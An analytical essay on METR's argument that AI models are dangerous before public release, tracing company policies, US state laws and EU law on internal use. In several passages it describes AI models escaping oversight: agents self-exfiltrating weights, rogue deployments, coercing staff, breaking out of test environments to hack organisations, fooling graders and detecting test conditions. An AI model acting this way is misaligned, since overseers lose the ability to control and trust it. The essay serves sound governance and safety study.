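# METR's argument that AI risk management must start before public release

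## What METR argued in January 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for the ability to cause severe harm, published a short essay called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* on 17 January 2025. In it, METR argues that a company can endanger the public with a model it has never released. Outsiders can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and the model can misbehave while the company is training or using it. A safety check shortly before release comes too late for most of these risks.

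METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, according to the EA Forum's entry *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. It is funded by donations but does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its donation page on Every.org. However, METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have given it access to their models.

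A large AI model begins with a training run, in which computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Further training, called fine-tuning, shapes how it behaves. The company's staff may then use the model to write code or run experiments before customers know about it. Many sources call this internal use "internal deployment". Public release comes when the company opens the model to customers, often through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. Pre-deployment testing takes place shortly before release. Its most serious part is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do things like help a novice build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

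Companies' frontier safety policies specify the precautions a model needs once it reaches a given capability. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such a policy by March 2025, when METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The essay therefore criticises an approach that METR helped to invent, and it lists METR's own past work among its examples of too much attention to the moment before release.

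### What the policies required at the time

The essay opens by claiming that many of these policies, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, "focus on pre-deployment testing". This is wrong about when the companies had promised to test. Two months earlier, METR's own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) had compared the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that all three required tests at regular intervals and after any large rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also noted that possessing a dangerous model is a risk if security is weak.

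OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in areas such as cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. OpenAI had to tighten security against theft by the time a model reached "high" without safeguards, whether or not it meant to release the model.

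OpenAI's policy left a gap around internal use. It defined deployment as release "for external impact", so a model that scored "high" could not go to customers, but no rule kept staff from using it. The policy mentioned limiting access to a short list of named people only as something that security "might require". Its single sentence on models with aims of their own called for dependable evidence that a model at the "critical" level would not start critical-risk tasks without being told to.

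Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also tied testing to development. The company aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with evaluations designed to detect when a model was approaching a dangerous threshold. The framework described five levels of security for weights, from ordinary login protection to specialised hardware. Only the top two of its four levels of deployment safeguards included monitoring of internal use, and Google DeepMind had not yet decided which capabilities called for which level. It left misaligned AI, which acts against the people running it, to future versions. The framework was still partly a plan, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) gave early 2025 as the target for full implementation.

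The essay does not name Anthropic, whose policy fits its description worst. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) applied its deployment standards to use by employees as well as customers. It set conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model, so the rules covered a dangerous model even in storage. If security lagged behind capability, Anthropic was to pause the training of comparable models and, as a last resort, delete weights. The policy also required access controls and monitoring for internal use of the company's more dangerous models. But it too postponed dealing with an AI that tries to subvert its operators. It came closest on AI R&D automation, the use of AI models to do the research that produces better ones, where Anthropic expected to require a strong argument about the risk of misaligned goals, with details to follow.

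METR's complaint is therefore fair about staff use at OpenAI, partly fair about staff use at Google DeepMind, and fair about misbehaving models at all the companies. It is unfair about theft and the timing of tests. The essay refers to the policies themselves, and the companies promised more in them than testing at launch, so it is hard to defend the essay as a description of what outsiders could see. Outsiders who see test results only on launch day will naturally think testing happens then, and OpenAI describes publishing its findings with each frontier model release in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

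### Cars, pathogens and reactors

Testing just before sale is normal for most goods. Carmakers crash-test cars, toy companies check for choking hazards, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. The main danger is to customers, so testing the product before they receive it is early enough. METR agrees that testing just before release would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

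METR argued that owning a powerful model, or using it in-house, can create externalities, which are costs to people who had no say in the decision. Unlike a car with bad brakes, which hurts nobody while it sits in the factory, a model that could help build a bioweapon is worth stealing even before its release.

Korzekwa (2023) had already made this point in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. He criticised policies that assume most harm occurs after an AI system is released. As a typical example, he cited a US Department of Defense diagram in which formal evaluation of a system follows its development. He gave two reasons why this approach fails for advanced AI, and METR's essay builds on only one of them.

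Nobody can yet reliably judge the safety of a finished AI by watching it, a problem METR leaves aside. Korzekwa cites a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human graders. He also cites simulated organisms that a researcher screened for fast replication in a separate test environment. They evolved to recognise that environment and stop replicating there. If advanced models do the same, passing a test before release proves little. METR's argument holds even if every test gives the right answer, because METR objects to when the tests happen.

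METR and Korzekwa both argue that an AI can do harm during development. It might reach the outside world through an internet connection, through a hardware flaw, or by talking one of its developers into helping. Korzekwa explains why product safety handles this badly. It prevents harm by granting influence only to systems that have passed a check, but the fear about advanced AI is that it will take influence nobody granted. Korzekwa worried only about the AI, while METR also worries about thieves and employees. This makes METR's case easier to accept for anyone who doubts that models will ever scheme against their makers, since someone could steal a valuable model file whatever the model's motives.

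METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology rather than to cars. Society demands strong security from people who handle these long before anyone deploys anything, and METR wants the same from developers whose models could automate AI R&D or build advanced bioweapons. The comparison takes up only one sentence of the essay but is important to its argument. It supports the main point, that rules can cover possession and handling, but is less helpful for deciding when the rules should apply. A laboratory generally knows which viruses it has, whereas an AI company has to test its model to find out what it can do, so a rule for "powerful AIs" requires an early test or a decent forecast.

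### Theft, insiders and the model itself

Theft becomes possible as soon as there is something worth copying. During training, a thief could take the copies of the model that engineers save along the way, and after training, the finished weights. METR also counts algorithmic secrets, the know-how that would let a thief train their own model.

In a footnote, METR argues that training a model is much less reversible than deploying or using it. If a company takes a model off its API, malicious customers can no longer use it, and if staff stop using it, the risks of staff use stop too. But even if the company halts all training and use, someone could still steal the stored weights. METR does not discuss deleting the weights, which would prevent the theft of any model not yet stolen, though the company would lose everything it spent on training it. Deletion would do nothing about copies already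 stolen or secrets that engineers remember.

METR says testing a model at release does "little" about theft of its weights. That seems right, because the test can show how much protection the weights need, but only weeks after they first need it.

The risk of insider misuse begins when staff get access to a model. An employee might use it to cause harm for ideological or practical reasons, and METR adds that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use incredibly powerful systems. Careful testing can add to what insiders could misuse. OpenAI's policy called for evaluating versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, and Anthropic's called for testing models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. This is sound testing practice, since a thief would remove the safeguards anyway, but it means that the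 least restrained version of a model may exist only inside the company. Cutting off staff access ends the danger. Testing a model after staff have started using it cannot undo what they have already done, and even an early test measures the model's abilities and does not measure an employee's intentions.

The danger from the model itself starts earliest, because it can arise during training or fine-tuning. METR is concerned here with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human direction. An agent with goals its developers never intended could sabotage AI research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or recruit human supporters by persuasion or threats. In later work, METR calls a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*, describes an exercise in which a tester embedded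 at Anthropic tried to find out how a malicious model might start one. Switching the model off ends this danger if every copy is on machines the company controls. If the model has already copied its weights elsewhere, the company is in the same position as after a theft.

METR says pre-deployment testing does "nothing" to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. This is true of misbehaviour before the test but overstated for misbehaviour afterwards, since a bad result could persuade a company to stop its own staff from using the model. The essay gives no example of a model misbehaving inside a company, so in January 2025 this part of the argument rested on reasoning about what agents might do.

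In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model on day 0. Staff start using it on day 10, the safety team tests it on day 60, customers get it through an API on day 70, and the company withdraws it from customers on day 100. Staff keep using it for a while before they stop too.

| Period | Theft | Misuse by insiders | Model pursuing unintended goals | Misuse by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
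| Training, before day 0 | Saved copies and secrets only | No | Yes | No |
| Storage, days 0–10 | Yes | No | Only if fine-tuning continues | No |
| Staff use, days 10–60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff use after the tests, days 60–70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public release, days 70–100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawn, staff still using it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody using it, weights kept | Yes | No | No | No |

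The tests on day 60 are early enough for the last column but too late for the others, because by then staff have had the model for 50 days and the finished weights have been exposed to theft for 60. If the company moved the tests to day 9, they would come before any staff use, which is a large improvement, but still after the weights exist. To know on day 0 how well to guard the weights, the company would have to test during training or forecast the model's abilities before training began. The policies of January 2025 did call for tests during training, so a company that followed its policy would do better than the one in the table, at least on theft.

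### Secrecy and consent

METR also makes an argument that does not depend on models being stolen or misused. Companies develop models in secret and announce them on release. METR argues that if those models put the public at risk before then, they do so without the public's knowledge or consent. It says that people deserve to know what a company is doing to limit the risk, and that independent experts should be able to examine those measures. In METR's view, closed-door testing by a few select organisations, of which METR is one, does not achieve this.

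Existing disclosure mostly followed release. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its evaluations when it deployed a model. If it kept a model for training or limited use, it expected to share the details with the US government. The public would then hear nothing about the models that most concerned METR. How much this matters depends on the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. If the gap is small, the public can judge the internal model fairly well from the released one.

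METR also thinks people need to know about new capabilities to prepare for them or have a say in them. Its example is a "helpful-only" image generator, one without the refusals, filters and watermarks that companies normally add before release. People who know that such a model can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene will be wary of pictures used as evidence, while others can be fooled. The example supports warning people early, but it is a little awkward for an argument about secret models, because someone outside the company has to get hold of the generator or build a similar one before the fake pictures circulate.

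METR does not ask companies to publish everything. In footnotes, it concedes that openness can weaken security and that keeping a model's existence quiet gives it some protection from theft. It compares responsible disclosure to how researchers handle a newly found software flaw, which they do not announce immediately.

The essay's subtitle calls pre-deployment testing inadequate as a framework for managing AI risk, but METR says in two footnotes that companies should not stop doing it. METR calls such testing "likely a necessary measure" and says it can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. METR wants the field to put more of its effort into earlier tests and forecasts, security and monitoring inside the company, and openness about models the public cannot yet use.

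## What METR proposed, and what companies and laws have adopted

The essay closes by calling for new "governance regimes" but does not draft any legislation. Its proposals are three short bullet points addressed to AI companies. Companies and lawmakers have since adopted much of what METR proposed, though not necessarily because METR proposed it. California's SB 53, for example, credits a state working group on frontier AI in its opening findings, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

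### Testing before staff get the model

METR wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not to build it if their precautions would be inadequate. It also wants them to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at a minimum before "widespread internal usage". The essay cites two 2024 papers on forecasting. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the scores of existing models to predict how others would perform. Snell and colleagues studied how much a model improves when given more computing time per question, which a company can use to make a finished model more capable without further training.

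The word "widespread" allows a small group of staff to use an untested model, and METR does not say how small. It can also be hard to say when widespread use begins. Pistillo (2026) collects examples from companies' own documents in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary that cites METR's essay. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more and more of them used it. A company in that position has to decide when use has grown enough to require testing, then test the snapshot it has at that point, knowing that further training will change the model.

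In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published companies' answers to a survey on safety practices. The survey asked whether outside evaluators had finished their safety tests before or after broad internal use. One company answered "before" and another "after". A third said outsiders had finished some tests before broad internal use, namely those for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). The company that answered "after" may still have run its own tests first. That would satisfy METR, which does not specify in its essay who should do the early testing.

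The answers on formal requirements varied just as widely. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort for internal use as for public release. OpenAI replied that if a model reached the "critical" level in its policy, or was forecast to, it would need extra safeguards during development whether or not the company released it. OpenAI said it had no such model and expected to update the policy before it had one.

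OpenAI did not overhaul its rules until August 2026, when its models were reaching the critical level in cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company said its original policy, written largely in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said OpenAI now had requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk.

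By November 2026 OpenAI had gone beyond METR's minimum. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. In the hypothetical timeline above, the reviews would fall on day 10, when staff first get the model, and on day 70. The first review also closes the gap around staff use in OpenAI's earlier policy.

A review can miss risks that its tests don't detect. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, so running the same tests earlier would not have helped. It did help that few people had the model and that OpenAI could pause their access while it wrote new tests. METR's essay doesn't mention releasing a model to staff in stages, which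 looks like a useful addition to its proposal.

### Securing weights and monitoring internal use

METR asks companies to secure their existing model weights before they develop more powerful models. This is the most demanding request in the essay, because a company with poor security would have to pause development until its security improved. Anthropic's 2024 policy already contained a version of this requirement, but the American state laws passed since then do not. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff, but it sets no standard for that protection and does not require anyone to delay a training run.

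Companies have strong reasons not to wait. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what protecting a very capable internal model could take: development machines cut off from the internet, strict limits on who can use the model, hardware that stops weights from leaving, checks for insider threats and vetting of suppliers. These measures cost money up front and slow the company down, while a rival that starts using a strong research model first can use it to pull further ahead. If only one company followed METR's rule, it would pay for security that also protects the public and would probably fall behind its competitors, so this proposal most needs the backing of a law.

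For rogue employees and misaligned agents, METR recommends better monitoring and other "AI control" measures, which aim to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives some idea of what companies had in place by late 2025. Two companies restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a research need, and gave them access for a limited time. One of the two also logged all inputs and outputs from internal use of its models and kept them for at least 30 days. The other applied its safeguards against misuse, including biological and cyber misuse, to internal use as well. A third company said only that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. OpenAI added monitoring after the July 2026 pause.

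The companies' policies also set thresholds for AI R&D automation, a danger that arises mainly inside the companies. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's threshold, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind has one for a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

### Outside scrutiny

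Finally, METR wants companies to publish how they will decide whether to scale up, when they will disclose dangerous capabilities, and how they will limit the risks of development and internal use. It also calls for much stronger whistleblower protections, so that the public has some assurance that companies follow their own policies.

METR has since done much of the outside checking. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated R&D. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ.

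In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-like access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

This is a large step towards what METR called for in its essay, since METR could examine work that no customer had seen. But the scrutiny is still private, which METR had criticized, and METR still depends on companies to invite it in. The public can read more than it could in January 2025, though readers of the Anthropic study have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence.

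### California and New York

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, comes closest to turning the essay's third proposal into law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the law, like METR, treats a model as potentially dangerous even when nobody is using it.

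Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

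SB 53 gives the public much less information than it gives the state. A company must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The summaries on internal use are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model while the public, which METR wanted to inform, does not.

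Kwon and Casper object that SB 53 never defines "extensively", so nobody can tell when ongoing development becomes regulated internal use. They are right that the word is undefined, but they overstate its effect, because it qualifies only the review that precedes a decision to release or use a model. The duties to describe security for unreleased weights, to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries to the state have no such threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also lists unreleased weights and internal use among the subjects a framework must cover. Some commentators treat SB 53 as a law about released models, but that describes only its public reports.

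Kwon and Casper's other objections are stronger. A company decides for itself which changes to a model are big enough to report. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it could be far more capable, even though no single change was big enough to report. The state also receives a summary without the underlying test data, so it has no independent way to check what the company says. With a released model, users, researchers and journalists would notice some of what the company left out.

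They suggest that lawmakers could base duties on what a system does, such as work the company relies on, or on a simple measure such as the total computing power used to run it. The first fits the risk better but depends on companies' own reports, while the second is easier to verify but cruder.

SB 53 also has a gap on theft, the danger that METR's essay begins with. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. That part of the definition therefore doesn't cover a theft until someone has been hurt, when a warning is of little use.

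New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and they need the regulator's agreement to send summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, even if they never release it. The new regulator can also add its own reporting requirements. But the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

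California bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to managers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who used it every month. But these rules cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of New York's law leaves out whistleblower protections, as well as the outside audits that earlier drafts required.

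Neither law covers a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. Company policies can cover such models. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code. The framework notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

### Whether EU law covers internal use

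The EU's AI Act has a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out how companies that sign it will meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Code requires more than either state law. As Pistillo quotes it, signatories must assess severe risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and they may continue to develop or use a model only if they find those risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of such risks.

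Kwon and Casper point out, however, that the detailed Model Report, with evaluation results, is due when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly see the company's general framework.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No separate report |
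| Report on a particular model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | To regulators, when the model goes on the market |
| Report on serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any stage of the model's life |

The Code applies only to models that the Act covers, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models used internally. Pistillo sets out both sides and calls it an open question.

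The argument that the EU AI Act covers unreleased systems is based on the Act's definitions. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. It also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to companies elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. An American company could therefore fall under the Act if its Paris staff work with an unreleased coding agent, or if it runs the agent only in California and sends the results to Paris.

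The case against coverage starts from the difference between a model and a system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market, and its definition excludes models used before that for research, development or prototyping. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law, also exempts some models used for purely internal processes. The exemption holds if the process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

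Pistillo answers that, under another part of the same recital, a model counts as being on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful research without tools and access to code, so this would cover most of the models that staff use. Otherwise, Pistillo adds, the Act would govern a company's weaker, specialised internal tools but not its most powerful ones. The European Commission's guidelines also give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo's reading seems the better one, but it relies heavily on a recital and may stretch the ordinary meaning of "market" further than a court would accept.

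Even if the Act generally covers internal use, it exempts systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company could argue that a model that runs AI experiments qualifies. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because the Act separately mentions "product-oriented" research and keeps it within the rules once a system is in service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it, but not a model that improves the training of the company's next product.

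The analogy is strained, as Pistillo partly concedes. Pure science can be done on a huge scale, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and a basic discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. Kwon and Casper also conclude that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify, but they cite earlier work by Pistillo for this, so their agreement adds little independent support.

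Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when staff begin to use the model, but it is unclear which earlier activities it covers. The exemption may matter most in the EU's first enforcement case, which concerns agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations.

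The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information in October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The request came after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

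Legal experts doubted that the Act covered the incidents, because both happened during testing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. These sources expected formal investigations to open in December 2026 or January 2027, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

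## Who agrees with METR and who does not

METR's essay drew little direct response. A bot copied it to LessWrong, a forum widely read by AI safety researchers, and the few works that cite it do so in passing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites METR, most likely this essay, for the claim that internal use could carry significant risks. Pistillo also cites the essay in his commentary on EU law. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists it in a footnote as earlier discussion.

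Most people who write about internal use now accept METR's point that a model can be dangerous before release, and they argue mainly about what companies should have to do and when. By November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for laws on internal use that go further than METR's proposals. People who don't want the law to regulate AI development disagree with METR more sharply.

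### Apollo Research and IAPS

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. METR had compared AI to pathogens and nuclear technology in a single sentence. Stix and colleagues developed the comparison in the paper by studying how other industries govern dangerous research, from experimental aircraft to new drugs. They gave most weight to biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because the harms from these resemble those from AI in how fast and far they spread and how hard they are to reverse. They found that these industries often restrict who may handle the material inside an organisation and share safety information with selected outsiders.

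They also give a reason for concern that METR's essay lacks. METR says that a test before release comes too late, but some models might never be released, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover them. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers, so a company that automates their work can use its lead to build a bigger one. It may then prefer to keep its best models to itself, and some could be used only inside the company until they are retired.

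The primer focuses on two scenarios. In the first, a company hands its AI research to a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The work gives the model access to computers and to the training of its successors, and nobody notices how it uses them. In the second, AI research speeds up so much inside one company that the company gains enormous power before the public or the government finds out, and democratic institutions weaken gradually or suddenly. This scenario develops METR's brief remark about a few individuals making decisions in secret. Neither scenario covers theft, METR's first danger.

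Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use begins, which is stricter than METR's minimum of testing before "widespread" use. They would also have companies limit access to staff who need it, and set up a board and a technical team to oversee internal use. Before giving staff a model, the company would write a system card describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Only selected staff and government agencies would see the card, whereas METR wants assurance for the public. Stix and colleagues also ask companies to plan with governments for emergencies, and suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for information.

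According to the primer, outsiders know very little about how companies use their own models. It describes minimal scrutiny of internal models as plausible, but with no public evidence either way. Its argument in April 2025 therefore relied mostly on incentives, much as METR's did. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, wrote about the same concern for a general audience with the primer's lead author that October (Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*).

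The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is closer to METR on theft. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, which makes them a prime target for thieves and saboteurs, including foreign states. They doubt that current security could stop such attackers. They share METR's worry about rogue deployments and models that leak themselves, and add that a model could corrupt its successors.

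Acharya and Delaney recommend that the US government share intelligence with the industry and evaluate more internal systems. METR addressed its three proposals to the companies, which makes sense for dealing with a rogue employee or a badly monitored agent. But a company cannot be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service by itself, so government help seems a necessary addition to METR's proposal on security. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues warn in a later IAPS report, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, that frameworks built for external release may miss the risks of internal use.

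*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* adds that an unreleased model that misbehaved could weaken the defences meant to catch it, because companies use such models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. The article infers from public materials that companies leave most internal use unmonitored. This inference is weak, since a company may monitor its staff's use without announcing it. One company in the Future of Life Institute's survey was logging everything.

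Support also comes from outside the AI safety field. Toh (2026), of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute concerned mainly with democracy and civil liberties, says in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses the public doesn't see, as well as public releases.

### Before staff use, or every quarter

Someone can agree that most of the danger comes from internal use and still not want legal duties to begin there. Companies rush to release models, so they will finish any paperwork that blocks a release on time, however badly they do it. Requiring the same work before internal use would make the rush start earlier and probably make it worse. Staff may use a long series of versions while training continues, so it would also be harder to say which version the duty applies to. Companies would also fight a requirement to disclose models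 they have not announced.

A company could instead report on a schedule, such as every quarter. Its reports would cover any unreleased model that was much more capable than its released models and that staff had been using for some time. The company could wait a few months before publishing to protect its product plans. Safety staff could do the work properly, and nobody would conclude that a model is harmless until customers have it. California's confidential summaries on internal use roughly follow this pattern.

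Under periodic reporting, staff may use a dangerous model for weeks before the next report. Supporters answer that companies should keep a safety buffer, with precautions strong enough for the models they could plausibly have in six months. Tests on today's model then serve as evidence about the next one. For example, a company might report in January with a six-month buffer. If progress continues at its current pace, the precautions will still be adequate when the company reports in April. If progress doubles in speed, the buffer runs out just as the April report is due. If it triples, the precautions become inadequate in March, and nobody outside the company learns of it until April.

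This argument applies when AI progresses at an ordinary pace, and its supporters accept that faster progress would require more frequent reports. The argument was easier to make in 2025. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that everything is now happening faster, and he wants the industry to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

Supporters of quarterly reports also disagree with METR less than it appears. METR asks companies to test models before widespread internal use, but not to publish the results at that point. A company could test a model in February, give it to staff in March and report on it in April, which would meet METR's minimum and satisfy those supporters. The main disagreement is over whether the law should require the February test. A legal requirement would give the company a deadline to meet before its researchers could use a better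 tool, which again raises the concern about rushed work.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before a company deploys a new model internally. The company would file a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, partly because some problems appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. Finishing the tests early would gain the company nothing, so it would have less reason to rush them.

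This version is stricter than METR's because it covers use by a small group of staff as well as widespread use, and it doesn't need to define "widespread". It applies only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. An auditor could let a company use a model early in an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and the company has a corrected one ready. Training could continue during the wait. annawang worries that banning it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

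Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to extracts in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He also wants the government to be able to block training or internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

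Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, supports these ideas but thinks they fall well short. In his group's forecasting model, a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Holding back a large training run for six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last figure is somewhat too low.

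If the forecasts are even roughly right, a short pause in training to improve security would help against theft but add very little time for anything else. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. METR's much more limited proposal is that a company should stop when its precautions are inadequate, but Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing what adequate precautions for superintelligent AI would be. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

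### The danger of delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying a model's release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Otherwise, following only half of METR's advice could make things worse, because the gap between internal and public models grows when a company withholds a model for months while its own staff keep using it.

The post imagines a company using one AI to build a more capable one, which it then releases. If the new AI can take over and has that goal, it does so after release. A safety check at release may still be too late, because the AI that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. By then, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Those people may also release it anyway because it is so useful in a race against other companies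 or countries.

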